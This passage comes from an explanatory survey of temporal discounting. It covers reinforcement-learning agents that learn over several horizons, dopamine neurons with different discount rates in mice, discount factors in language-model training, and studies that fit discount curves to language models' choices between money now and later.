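|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 40 items worth 1 each | 16–32 steps | 2–32 steps |
| Goal reaching | A goal worth 40, with 40 lava cells costing 0.1 each | 32–512 steps | 8–512 steps on all but two seeds |
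| Four Rooms | A jackpot worth 36 that disappears after 2,116 steps, and eight items worth 0.5 each | About 128 steps, with 32–64 close behind | 128 steps on two seeds, 64 on one, 32 on one, and poor horizons on five |

The agent's total reward stayed between 36 and 40 out of a possible 40 in every task, close to the total with the best fixed horizons. The gate was less reliable at choosing horizons. In goal reaching, it favored horizons outside the good range on seeds 5 and 18, even though Samiei and colleagues had by then widened that range to include 8 and 16 steps. In Four Rooms, it favored poor horizons on five seeds, more than it got right, and the reported seeds add up to nine rather than ten. The agent still reached the jackpot on every seed, including some where a single-table agent with the same discount factor did not. It collected the small items less consistently, which Samiei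 and colleagues attribute partly to the gate's choices and partly to a lack of time after the jackpot.

The experimenters also helped the agent adapt by restarting its exploration at each change of task and switching to a learning rate they had picked for the new task. They didn't compare the agent with other adaptive methods, so it remains unclear how much the learned gate contributes.

It is also odd that an undiscounted target led to a horizon of 16 steps. In a fully observed environment, a fully trained table with γ = 1 satisfies the undiscounted equation exactly, while one with a smaller γ misses by (1 − γ) times the next value. Samiei and colleagues prove that the gate finds the horizon with the highest total reward under certain conditions, including that every table has finished learning and that the best horizon's table comes closest to satisfying the undiscounted equation. Since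 one of the ten tables has γ = 1, these two conditions can both hold only if the unlimited horizon is best, which it wasn't in any of the three tasks.

The likelier explanation is that the long-horizon tables were inaccurate. The tables record only the agent's position and direction, not which items remain. The next few steps look much the same whether 30 items remain or 10, but the total reward still to come is very different, so a long-horizon table averages over very different situations. If this explanation is right, the gate favored short horizons because they gave better estimates, much as Jiang and colleagues' planner did.

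A designer can also build the direction of the shift into the gate. *Q(γ_H)* (Albelaihi and Altahhan, 2026) uses a fixed formula that puts more weight on long horizons when one action looks clearly better than the rest, and on short ones when the actions look alike. On Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the weighted average of the five discount factors rose from 0.782 to 0.816 during training. The rise reflects the agent becoming more decisive, not discovering a need for patience. Equal weights would have given an average of 0.872, and ordinary Q-learning did best with a discount factor of 0.97. The agent nevertheless took 6% fewer steps over the whole of training than the best fixed-discount agent.

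Albelaihi and Altahhan's comparisons also give some evidence about risk. They picked the best of five discount factors for each standard algorithm on a grid beside a cliff, with and without a 10% chance of slipping. Slipping lowered the best γ for Q-learning from 0.99 to 0.70, as one would expect if danger shortens the useful horizon. But it raised the best γ from 0.97 to 0.99 for SARSA, which learns from the action it takes next instead of the best one. Longer horizons fairly consistently work better when rewards are further apart, but the effect of risk seems to depend on the algorithm as well.

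### Dopamine neurons with different discount rates

Brains may also learn over several horizons at once. Many dopamine neurons fire roughly in proportion to the prediction error of temporal-difference learning. When an unexpected cue signals a later reward, that error is about equal to the reward's discounted value. A neuron's responses to cues for different delays therefore show how steeply it discounts.

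Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, used this to measure individual neurons in mice. Each of four odors signaled that water would arrive after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds). They recorded 78 neurons identified as dopamine neurons by their response to light, and analyzed the 50 whose responses were strong and predictable enough. For each neuron, they counted spikes from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds after the odor and fitted both an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to the four average responses.

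The exponential curves fitted better. The mean discount factor was 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A neuron one standard deviation below the mean gives a reward 3.75 seconds away about 2% of its full weight, and a neuron one standard deviation above gives it about 38%. An earlier study had found hyperbolic discounting in single dopamine neurons. Masset and colleagues suspect that its measure of zero delay was misleading because it used the response to an unannounced reward, which tends to be especially large.

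In a second task, 13 mice watched a virtual corridor move past at a fixed speed and got a reward at the end. As the reward came closer, some neurons fired faster and others more slowly. In continuous time, the prediction error before the reward is

δ(t) = dV/dt + ln(γ) V(t).

The first term is positive because value rises on the way to the reward, and the second is negative because γ is below 1. The signal can therefore rise in a neuron with a high γ and fall in one with a low γ, even if both use the same value V. Masset and colleagues fitted a shared value curve to 90 neurons, with a separate discount factor, gain and baseline for each. The discount factors averaged 0.42 per second. For the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the discount factors estimated in the two tasks had a rank correlation of 0.45, which suggests that a neuron's discount rate is partly stable across tasks.

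Masset and colleagues suggest that an animal could discount roughly hyperbolically by combining these exponential signals, as Kurth-Nelson and Redish's micro-agents do. They did not test whether the combination matches what mice choose, because neither task offered a choice between delays. The nearest thing to a behavioral measure was how much the mice licked in anticipation of the water, which did not correlate with the neurons' discount rates in either task. Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology quotes Masset as saying that the next step is to understand how the brain uses this machinery in real decisions.

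The different discount rates could also be useful for estimating when a reward will come. If a reward of size R is t steps away, its values under γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.6 are 0.9^t R and 0.6^t R. Their ratio is 1.5^t, which gives the delay whatever the size of the reward. Masset and colleagues could use the neurons' responses to the odors to estimate when the water would come. A brain or an artificial agent might therefore keep short-horizon values to estimate delays, without giving later rewards less weight when it chooses.

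In a related study the same year, Sousa, Paton and colleagues found that dopamine neurons together encode a map of when a reward might arrive and how large it might be, according to Paton's research institute, the Champalimaud Foundation (2025). This population code predicted the animals' anticipatory behavior, whereas Masset and colleagues found no such link for individual neurons' discount rates. The neurons' tuning also changed when rewards usually came late. Discounting could still be a stable property of each cell if all the neurons become more patient together but keep their order from least to most patient.

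Other experiments suggest where the differences might come from. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals in different parts of the rat striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, discount future rewards at different rates. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* traces a discount factor below 1 to one circuit's response, in which later inhibition outweighs earlier excitation. The brain may therefore have a range of discount rates built in and learn mainly which to use.

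### When a learned horizon would be a preference

An agent may take $50 now over $80 in four days because it has learned that runs often end early, because its estimate of the $80 is unreliable, or because it gives later rewards less weight even when they are certain. The short horizon is a preference only in the last case.

If a short horizon only helps an agent learn from limited data, it should lengthen as the agent gets more data. One could test this with Samiei and colleagues' agent by replacing its ten tables with exact values, calculated from a state that includes the remaining items, and retraining only the gate. If the gate then moved to the longest horizons, the agent had been using the short ones to compensate for bad estimates. An agent that has learned to expect danger should also become more patient after enough experience of waiting safely.

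A preference should persist through both changes. The clearest case would be an agent that predicts both rewards accurately, has learned that waiting is safe, and still gives up the larger one. The experimenter would also need to vary the amounts and delays, because a single choice can fit very different discount factors. In one of Samiei and colleagues' examples, an agent can take 10 immediately, or receive nothing now, 50 at the next step and −50 at the step after that. The second option is worth 50γ − 50γ², so a very impatient agent (γ below about 0.28) and a very patient one (γ above about 0.72) would both take the 10.

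An experimenter could offer mice a choice between a small early drink and a larger later one while recording the same dopamine neurons, then check whether a weighted sum of the neurons' discount curves predicts when a mouse will wait. Even a good prediction wouldn't show that the neurons influence the choice, since training might have shaped both. Stronger evidence would come from suppressing the fastest-discounting neurons while the mouse chooses. If those neurons help set its preference, the mouse should then wait for the larger drink more often, even though what it has learned about the delays hasn't changed.

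## Training settings: the discount factors used on language models

A language model first learns without rewards. When developers later add rewards, they usually leave them undiscounted, and when they do discount, they almost always measure delay in tokens or turns. The discount factor γ in a language model's training code is therefore weak evidence of how the model would choose between payments on different dates.

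### What each stage of training scores

In pretraining, a program feeds the model text and raises the probability the model gives to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is that probability. The total loss counts every token equally, and there is no reward to discount. Suppose that in 70 of 100 otherwise identical passages, someone takes $1,000 now over $2,000 in a year. The loss is lowest when the model gives that choice a probability of 0.7, so the model learns to reproduce the impatient choice at that rate even though its training program contains no discount. Instruction tuning, the next stage, applies the same token-by-token objective to examples of good answers.

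In preference-based reinforcement learning, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as a one-step problem. The whole answer is a single action, and it does not affect which prompt comes next. Implementations usually set γ = 1 so that every token counts as part of the same action. The objective is to maximize

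E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is the reward model's rating, and the second term penalizes the model π for drifting from its starting point π_ref. The sum over time has disappeared. If the ratings are indifferent between patient and impatient advice, the penalty should keep the model close to whatever it advised before.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the reward model with a program that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and a developer could treat each token as a step and discount the reward by the number of steps. In *GEM*, a collection of training environments, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) observe that successful work of this kind tends to use one reward at the end and γ = 1. The expected return is then the model's accuracy.

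| Stage | What it scores | Span of one score | Usual discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and instruction tuning | Probability of the actual next token | One token | None, since there are no rewards |
| Preference-based training | A reward model's rating | One answer | γ = 1 |
| Training on checkable answers | Whether the final answer is correct | Reasoning and answer | γ = 1 |
| Training of multi-turn agents | Whether the task is complete, sometimes partial progress | Up to dozens of turns | γ = 1, or 0.9 to 0.95 per turn |

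Even with γ = 1, delay matters if answers have a maximum length. An answer that is unfinished at the limit gets no reward, so the weight on a correct answer is 1 up to the limit and 0 beyond it, like the fixed end date in the first section. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two models trained with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and a limit of about 16,000 tokens. Both models wrote longer and longer reasoning until many answers exceeded the limit and accuracy fell. The share of answers over the limit then levelled off below 100%, which Yeo and colleagues take as a sign that the limit was acting as a length penalty.

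### Token time and described time

If a developer sets γ = 0.999 per token, a reward loses half its value for every 693 tokens of delay, or about every 14 seconds for a model that writes 50 tokens a second. A model that applied the same discount to real time would choose $1,000 now over $2,000 in 15 seconds.

The training program multiplies the score of an answer by γ^K, where K is the number of tokens in the answer. "Take the $1,000" and "take the $2,000" are equally long, so the discount shrinks both scores by the same proportion, and whichever answer the rater or checking program prefers still scores higher.

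A token discount can still change such a choice if one answer takes more thought. Suppose a grader gives 1 for choosing the $2,000 and 0.85 for choosing the $1,000. The model reaches the first answer after 200 tokens spent working out the interest rate, and the second after 20. With γ = 0.999, the discounted scores are 0.819 and 0.833, so training favors the $1,000. The model would look impatient about money only because the patient answer took more tokens to write.

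### Discounting the reasoning

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, discount on purpose, to make long reasoning cheaper. They score each answer by

R = γ^K r_e + r_f,

where r_e is 1 if the answer is correct, K counts only the reasoning tokens, and r_f is a separate reward for correct formatting. When they discounted the entire response instead, accuracy on grade-school math problems fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because the model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

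Their main theorem says that correctness comes first and length second when γ is close enough to 1. Let p be the probability that a policy answers correctly, and L the average length of its correct answers. For γ near 1, the policy's discounted return is approximately

p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)].

As γ approaches 1, the bracket approaches 1 for every policy, so even a small difference in p outweighs any difference in length. If two policies have the same p, the one with the smaller L scores higher. Any policy that is optimal for all γ sufficiently close to 1 therefore has the highest possible accuracy and the shortest correct answers among policies with that accuracy.

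How close to 1 γ must be depends on how the alternatives differ in accuracy and length. Suppose a model can be right 90% of the time with 200 tokens of reasoning or 80% of the time with 100. The longer reasoning scores higher only if γ is above about 0.9988. If the shorter reasoning is right 89% of the time, the threshold rises to about 0.9999. Ayoub and colleagues also derive a general bound, but it depends on how many different texts the model could produce, which makes it far too close to 1 to be useful. In practice, they looked for the γ that shortened answers most without lowering training accuracy.

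They trained four models with GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Some of the results on test problems were:

| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 / discounted | Mean tokens, γ = 1 / discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% / 81.1% | 125 / 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% / 64.6% | 491 / 385 |
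| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1% / 34.8% | 798 / 684 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% / 35.7% | 1,060 / 708 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% / 61.0% | 1,134 / 716 |

Across all twelve comparisons, discounting shortened answers by 13% to 43%, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 points. Accuracy stayed this close partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. They also trained the discounted models on more answers where needed, to make up for the shorter length. The only accuracy gains of about ten points were on AMC 2023, a small set of contest problems. In a separate test on a fifth model, lower values of γ shortened answers further but could reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts.

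Ayoub and colleagues treat a small fixed penalty per token as equivalent to discounting, but the two differ when the model fails. Under discounting, a wrong answer scores 0 at any length, so only the per-token penalty gives the model a reason to cut short a hopeless attempt.

Yeo and colleagues applied the discount in another way, with more harmful results. They used PPO and gave each token credit for later rewards, discounted from that token onwards. They also let each kind of reward have its own γ, because they expected a penalty for repeated phrases to work best if it fell mainly on the tokens nearby. With the repetition discount held at 0.99, the discount on the correctness reward made a large difference:

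| Discount on correctness | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% | 32.4% |
| 1 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| 0.999 | 55.2% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 32.0% |
| 0.99 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 25.5% |

Training with a discount factor of 0.99 left the model worse on all four tests than before. The model also wrote "alternatively" more often and abandoned approaches that did not quickly lead to an answer. In one sample, it tries a quadratic p with p(p(x)) = x, switches to the idea that p must be invertible, runs into a problem, and switches again. Yeo and colleagues suggest that only the tokens shortly before the correct answer received much reward, so the model undervalued the intermediate steps. They compare this to a failure to delay gratification.

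The missing γ^t discussed in the theory section helps explain why the two methods behave so differently. If the only reward r comes at the last token, T, the value that follows token t is γ^(T−t) r. Multiplying by γ^t, as the exact gradient requires, gives γ^T r for every token. Ayoub and colleagues' single score has this form, so the first step of a correct solution gets as much credit as the last. Without the γ^t, a token 1,000 places before the end gets 0.00004 of the reward at γ = 0.99, and the last token gets all of it. Ayoub and colleagues' method lowers the value of a long answer as a whole, while omitting γ^t leaves the answer's early reasoning with almost no training signal. The jumpy reasoning that Yeo and colleagues saw may therefore reflect poor credit assignment more than a learned preference for quick results.

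Their correctness reward also depended directly on length. In one set of runs, a correct answer earned 2 if it was very short and 1 if it was close to the length limit, while a wrong answer lost 10 if it was very short and almost nothing near the limit. Even with γ = 1, the model earns more reward by finishing early when it is probably right and continuing when it is probably wrong. Ordinary discounting has the same effect because it makes a later penalty count for less.

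### Discounting over turns

An agent that edits files or manages a calendar works in turns, writing a command and receiving a tool's result before writing the next command. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Turn-PPO* that existing implementations usually treat each token as a step, and they propose treating the whole response in a turn as one action. This choice determines how often the discount factor γ is applied. With γ = 0.99, a reward after 20 turns of 200 tokens each keeps 82% of its value if the steps are turns, and practically none if they are tokens.

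Many developers don't discount rewards across turns. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that some work on interactive environments uses a single reward at the end. *EPO* (2025), which trains agents on simulated household chores and science experiments, combines such a reward with γ = 1, so a success after 30 turns counts as much as one after five. Applying GRPO to a whole interaction has the same effect, because the algorithm treats the interaction as one action.

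Liu and colleagues see this as a drawback because it removes the incentive to finish quickly. They trained a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. The best strategy is to halve the range each time, which never takes more than six guesses. Lower values of γ led to fewer guesses, and the model learned this strategy only when γ was below 1. Liu and colleagues add that developers who use GRPO get efficient behavior by tuning the maximum number of turns instead.

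*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which many of the turns are necessary, unlike the guessing game, where extra turns are a waste. Its agents handled requests in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, such as moving a wake-up alarm and turning off the others. After each turn in training, a program reran the tests that define success and rewarded the agent for any increase in the fraction passed. Raising γ from 0.95 to 1 increased the share of completed test tasks from 68.5% to 71.5% for a model with 4 billion parameters, from 68.2% to 78.2% for one with 9 billion, and from 65.1% to 78.7% for one with 35 billion. Each figure averages three training runs, and the runs with γ = 0.95 varied a good deal for the two larger models, so the size of the gap is uncertain. With GiGPO, a rival method, raising γ also helped the two larger models but made almost no difference for the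 smallest.

Ma and colleagues call the cause a length tax. At γ = 0.95, adding one turn that changes nothing in the apps reduces the value of all later rewards by 5%, as seen from every earlier turn. Checking the list of alarms before changing one is such a turn. In more than 90% of the groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt got the highest average credit. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, this was true of only 5% to 16% of groups. The 9-billion-parameter model learned to take fewer turns on tasks of every difficulty, and failed more often:

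| Task difficulty | Mean turns, γ = 1 / 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 / 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 / 14.0 | 95.2% / 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 / 18.0 | 78.7% / 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 / 24.1 | 19.4% / 9.8% |

These agents had become hasty even though half of their training signal, a comparison of whole attempts, remained undiscounted.

*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le and colleagues, 2025) recommends γ = 0.9 for math problems that a model solves by writing and running code. Average accuracy on two tests was 46.9% at 0.9, compared with 46.2% at 1, 45.1% at 0.7 and 45.4% at 0.5. The agents took at most three turns, so at 0.9 the first turn still got at least 81% of the final reward, and the discount could penalize length only slightly. The advantage over γ = 1 is doubtful. The scores for γ = 1 are identical to those of a run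 without partial rewards for wrong answers, another improvement the paper proposes, so the comparison may mix two changes. Without the partial rewards, adding the discount lowered the average from 46.2% to 45.3%.

Some environments penalize time directly. In the version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban that Li and colleagues use, a fixed penalty is subtracted from the reward for every move. Such a penalty never causes preference reversals, but it differs from a discount factor. Suppose each day of delay costs an agent $5. Waiting four more days to get $80 instead of $50 gains $30 and costs $20, so the agent waits, however far off both payments are. Waiting four more days to get $8 instead of $5 gains $3 and costs $20, so it takes the $5. An exponential discounter would treat the two pairs alike, because the ratio of the later payment to the earlier one is the same in both. Someone who fitted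 discount factors to this agent's choices would conclude that it discounts small sums faster than large ones, as people often do.

### From training discounts to choices about money

A discount over tokens or turns can teach a model to be brief, or to be hasty if the discount is too steep. It can directly teach a preference between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year only if the training tasks include such choices. Whatever the value of γ, outcomes after the episode ends don't affect training. Training with γ = 1 teaches the model only that a correct answer is worth the same after 5,000 tokens as after 50.

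The content of the scores can affect how a model treats delay. If raters prefer cautious financial advice, preference-based training will push the model towards the $2,000, whatever γ is. An agent that runs a simulated shop and is scored on its bank balance at the end of a simulated year has reason to learn to wait for returns. In such a task, token time and described time may no longer be separate. If each turn covers a month, γ = 0.95 per turn amounts to 0.54 per year, so $2,000 in a year is worth about $1,080 now. A developer who chose that γ to stabilize training would also be teaching the agent to be nearly indifferent between the two payments.

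These experiments do not show whether a discount on tokens carries over to choices about money, because none of them asked the trained models to choose between payments on different dates. Ayoub and colleagues measured accuracy and length, Yeo and colleagues also counted changes of approach, and Ma and colleagues counted completed tasks and turns.

The missing experiment would train several copies of one model on the same math problems, changing only γ, with several runs for each value. Experimenters would then offer every copy $1,000 now or a larger sum later, vary the sum and the delay, and repeat the choices with both payments further in the future. Each copy would answer once with no limit on reasoning and once immediately. If the copies differ only when they are free to reason, the discount has changed how long they reason. If they also differ when they answer immediately, it may have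 changed how they value the future, but ruling out an effect of brevity itself would require another copy trained to write short answers without a discount. A second version could use the simulated shop and vary the per-turn γ. The training discount is more likely to affect choices about money there, because the turns already represent months.

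## Questionnaires: which curve fits language models' choices

Several research groups have offered language models a choice between money now and more money later, and fitted discount curves to the answers. One group reports hyperbolic discounting in GPT-4o and other capable models, another reports exponential discounting, and a third found no orderly curve in most of the models it tested. Some of this disagreement may come from how the groups turned choices into curves.

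### From choices to a curve

Suppose an experimenter repeatedly asks a model to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum in 12 months. The model takes the later payment in 10% of trials when it is $1,200, 32% when it is $1,400, 68% when it is $1,600 and 90% when it is $1,800. The experimenter fits a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

P(later) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(m − M))).

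Here m is the later sum as a multiple of $1,000, M is the multiple at which the model picks each option half the time, and s sets how sharply the choices switch around M. These answers give M = 1.5, so the model values $1,500 in 12 months as much as $1,000 now, and $1,500 is its indifference point. The reciprocal, 1/1.5 or about 0.67, is the weight the model gives to money 12 months away, which is one point on its discount curve.

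A single point can't reveal the curve's shape. An exponential curve with γ = 0.967 per month and a hyperbolic one with k = 0.042 per month both pass through it, but they predict different indifference points at other delays:

| Delay | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $1,034 | $1,042 |
| 12 months | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| 60 months | $7,594 | $3,500 |

The experimenter therefore repeats the procedure at many delays, fits each curve to all the points and compares the average errors. The two curves are easiest to tell apart at long delays. The reciprocal equals the discount weight only if the value of money to the model is proportional to the amount. If four times the money is worth only twice as much to the model, an indifference point of $4,000 means a weight of 0.5, not 0.25.

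In *LLM economicus?*, an early example, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) fixed the later payment instead. They offered nine models a choice between up to $1,000 now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years, asking each of 217 questions 100 times. The immediate sum at which a model switched, divided by $1,000, is the weight it gave the later payment, so a switch at $400 means a weight of 0.4. Only three models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, passed a competence test that required them to prefer some money to none and to value money less the later it came. All three discounted more steeply than people. Ross and colleagues fitted only a hyperbolic curve, so their results don't show which shape fits best.

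### GPT-4o's hyperbolic curve

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared hyperbolic and exponential discount curves. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months, then used a logistic fit to estimate the indifference point for each delay. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's indifference points closely, while an exponential one fitted poorly. Across several models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the exponential fit got worse.

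If larger models merely gave less noisy answers, both fits should have improved, so the opposite trends suggest that the shape of the curve changes with scale. But the exponential error could grow partly because the larger models in the sample discount more steeply. For a model that hardly discounts over five years, the two curves are nearly identical. With k = 0.001 per month, for example, an exponential curve can match the hyperbolic one to within 0.001 at every delay.

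Mazeika and colleagues excluded models without a consistent discount curve from the main analysis. This is reasonable, since an indifference point means little if a model's answers do not depend on the amount, but it limits the result to models that have a consistent curve.

The range of payments could also affect which models have usable curves. To give up $1,000 now, an exponential discounter that halves the value of money every year would need $32,000 in five years, slightly more than the largest payment offered. A hyperbolic discounter that also halves it in the first year would need only $6,000. At the longest delays, the questions could therefore locate the hyperbolic model's indifference point but not the exponential one's.

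### Exponential curves and human-like framing effects

The preprint *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* finds instead that language models discount exponentially, unlike people, but respond to three changes in the question much as people do.

The magnitude effect is the tendency to discount large sums less steeply than small ones. *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect* also describes the hidden-zero effect, in which people wait more often if the question spells out what they won't get, as in "$20 now and $0 in two weeks". The sign effect is a difference in how steeply people discount gains and losses. In *Stuck in Time*, people discounted gains more steeply than losses, whether the money was in the future or the past.

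The models did not show the decimal effect, in which people are more patient about odd amounts like $25.12 than about round ones like $25.00. The preprint takes this as evidence that the models are not simply repeating published findings from their training data. That evidence is fairly weak, because the decimal effect is much less well known than the magnitude effect. A model could also learn the magnitude effect from ordinary people's writing about money, without being trained on papers about it.

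The preprint's explanation relies on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents words. Words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The embeddings of large sums of money were closer to those of words about delay and the future, so the preprint suggests that seeing a large sum makes the model more likely to choose the later option. But people often write about large sums together with long periods, as in mortgages and pensions, and this could explain both the embeddings and the choices. Stating the same value in dollars and in yen could test the explanation. If the size of the number matters, the model should be more patient in yen, where the number is larger.

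The magnitude effect could also reconcile this result with GPT-4o's hyperbolic curve. Suppose a model discounts exponentially, but by a factor of 0.5 per year for sums up to $2,000 and 0.7 per year for sums above $5,000. It would give up $1,000 now for no less than $2,000 in one year or about $5,950 in five. Dividing $1,000 by these sums gives 0.5 and 0.168. A hyperbolic curve with k = 1 per year gives almost the same values, 0.5 and 0.167, although the model doesn't discount any sum hyperbolically.

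This happens because the experimenter has to offer larger sums at longer delays, and the model discounts larger sums less steeply. Fixing the later payment, as Ross and colleagues did, removes the problem. If the later payment is always $1,000, the same model would accept $500 now instead of waiting one year and about $31 now instead of waiting five, as an exponential discounter should. GPT-4o's curve might therefore change shape if an experimenter fixed the later sum and varied the immediate one.

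### Models without an orderly curve

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, asked a more basic question: whether models want more money for a longer wait. They tested versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, all with openly available weights, on payments from $6 to $85 and delays of up to 180 days. They then fitted the probability of choosing the later payment as

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b_d d + b_p r),

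where σ is the logistic function, d is the number of days between the payments, and r is the premium, the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the sooner one.

Most models showed no orderly trade-off between delay and premium. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-4B accepted a smaller premium for a longer wait. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which needed larger premiums for longer delays with or without written reasoning, though the premiums differed in size between the two modes.

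The formula can't be used to determine which curve fits best, because it assumes the curve's shape. The model is indifferent when b₀ + b_d d + b_p r = 0, so the required premium is a linear function of delay, r = c + kd. The weight of the later payment relative to the sooner one is then 1/(1 + c + kd), which is exactly hyperbolic if c = 0. If c is positive, the model requires a fixed extra premium for any delay, however short.

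The payments also make mild discounting hard to detect. Even the smallest premium in Tak and colleagues' set of moved dates was 17% for a wait of at most six weeks, so a chooser who discounted at 5% a year would take nearly every later payment they offered and show almost no trade-off. This might explain some of the flat results, but not Qwen3-4B's preference for longer waits at lower premiums.

### Answers that resemble interest calculations

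Newer models often answer as if they were applying an interest rate. *EconEvals*, which asks models to choose on a user's behalf, fitted annual rates between 3.8% and 11.4% for 16 models released up to November 2025. GPT-5's rate was 4.9%, Claude 4.5 Opus's 5.3% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 11.3%. All but one model scored at least 0.80 out of 1 for how closely their choices matched a single rate, and newer models tended to score higher. Giving the user one of 36 names had little effect on the rates of the six models tested.

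At these rates, the curves are hard to tell apart even with careful questions. Suppose a model requires 5% more to wait one year. An exponential discounter would need about $128 in five years to give up $100 now, and a hyperbolic one about $125. Fitting a single annual rate assumes exponential discounting, but fitting a separate annual rate for each delay would show the curve's shape. A hyperbolic model's rate should fall as the delay gets longer.

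In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Ashok (2025) asked seven models what payment in one year, and what payment in ten years, would be as attractive as $100 now. They asked each model each question 100 times and took its median answer. The median across the seven models was $105 for one year and $259 for ten.

The prompt told the models that no calculation was needed, but $259 is what $100 becomes after ten years at 10% compound interest. At the same rate, the one-year answer would be $110. The 5% return for one year and the higher one for ten might come from what savings accounts and shares typically pay. If so, the answers reflect market returns more than the models' preferences.

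Erdem and Ashok turned the amounts into the β and δ of quasi-hyperbolic discounting. If X is the one-year amount and Y the ten-year amount, then

δ = (X/Y)^(1/9) and β = 100/(δX).

With $105 and $259, δ is about 0.90 and β is about 1.05. A β above 1 is the opposite of present bias. The medians for the seven models and 53 countries together were $200 and $1,000, which give β = 0.60 and δ = 0.84, a strong present bias.

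The reported parameters are less reliable than the amounts. Erdem and Ashok found δ above 1 for four models, which would mean the models valued later money more, and took this as a sign of poor reasoning. But the models' median amounts were all at most $110 for one year and at least $150 for ten years, so δ cannot be above about 0.97 for any of them. The error seems to be in the calculation rather than in the models' answers.

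A model may also recognize the experiment and follow the discount curve that textbooks attribute to people, or the one they recommend. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reports that one model explained its switch to a later payment by citing a common human pattern that often involves hyperbolic discounting.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in almost every part of the design:

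| Source | Payments | Delays | Curve fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Up to $1,000 now, or $1,000 later | 1 month to 50 years | Hyperbolic only |
| Mazeika and colleagues | $1,000 now, or $500 to $30,000 later | 1 to 60 months | Exponential and hyperbolic |
| Tak and colleagues | $6 to $80 sooner, or $7 to $85 later | 7 to 180 days | Straight-line premium |
| *EconEvals* | $100 now, or $100.10 to $250 later | 1 month to 5 years | Exponential only |
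| Erdem and Ashok | $100 now, or an amount the model names | 1 and 10 years | β-δ |

The models differ as well. GPT-4o is much more capable than Qwen3-4B, and Mazeika and colleagues might have excluded some of the models in which Tak and colleagues found no orderly trade-off, so the two results could both be right. Differences in prompt language and reasoning training may add to the variation. It is also unsettled whether language models discount more or less steeply than people, since *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* found much shallower discounting than people's on a standard 27-item questionnaire. That paper describes which function fits language models as an open question.

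Averaging can change the shape too, as in the earlier example of a model that follows two writers equally often, with yearly discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. To give up $1,000 now, the patient writer needs $1,111 in one year or $1,694 in five, and the impatient one needs $2,000 or $32,000. Between those amounts the model picks each option half the time, so its indifference point could be anywhere in the range. If the fitted curve settles in the middle, the result depends on what the experimenter varied and on the scale of the fit:

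| Middle of the range | Weight at 1 year | Weight at 5 years | Resulting curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate sums, in dollars | 0.70 | 0.31 | Flattens, like a hyperbola |
| Later sums, on a logarithmic scale | 0.67 | 0.14 | Exponential |
| Later sums, in dollars | 0.64 | 0.06 | Steepens |

Mazeika and colleagues varied the later sum, so this kind of mixture would not have produced their hyperbolic curve for GPT-4o.

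Answers may also look hyperbolic because the choices are difficult. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, found that people's answers look more hyperbolic when their choices are inconsistent, they are unsure of their own valuations, or the problem is more complex. Nearly the same pattern appeared in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay.

For example, suppose a chooser's true yearly discount factor is 0.8, but they are unsure how to apply it, so they answer halfway between the correct weight and 0.5. Their weights are 0.65 after one year, 0.41 after five and 0.30 after ten, which fall steeply at first and then slowly, although the true discounting is exponential. If this uncertainty were the main reason language models look hyperbolic, larger models should look less hyperbolic because they calculate better, but Mazeika and colleagues found that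 they look more so. A direct test would be to give models problems that need the same arithmetic but involve no delayed rewards, as Enke and colleagues did with people.
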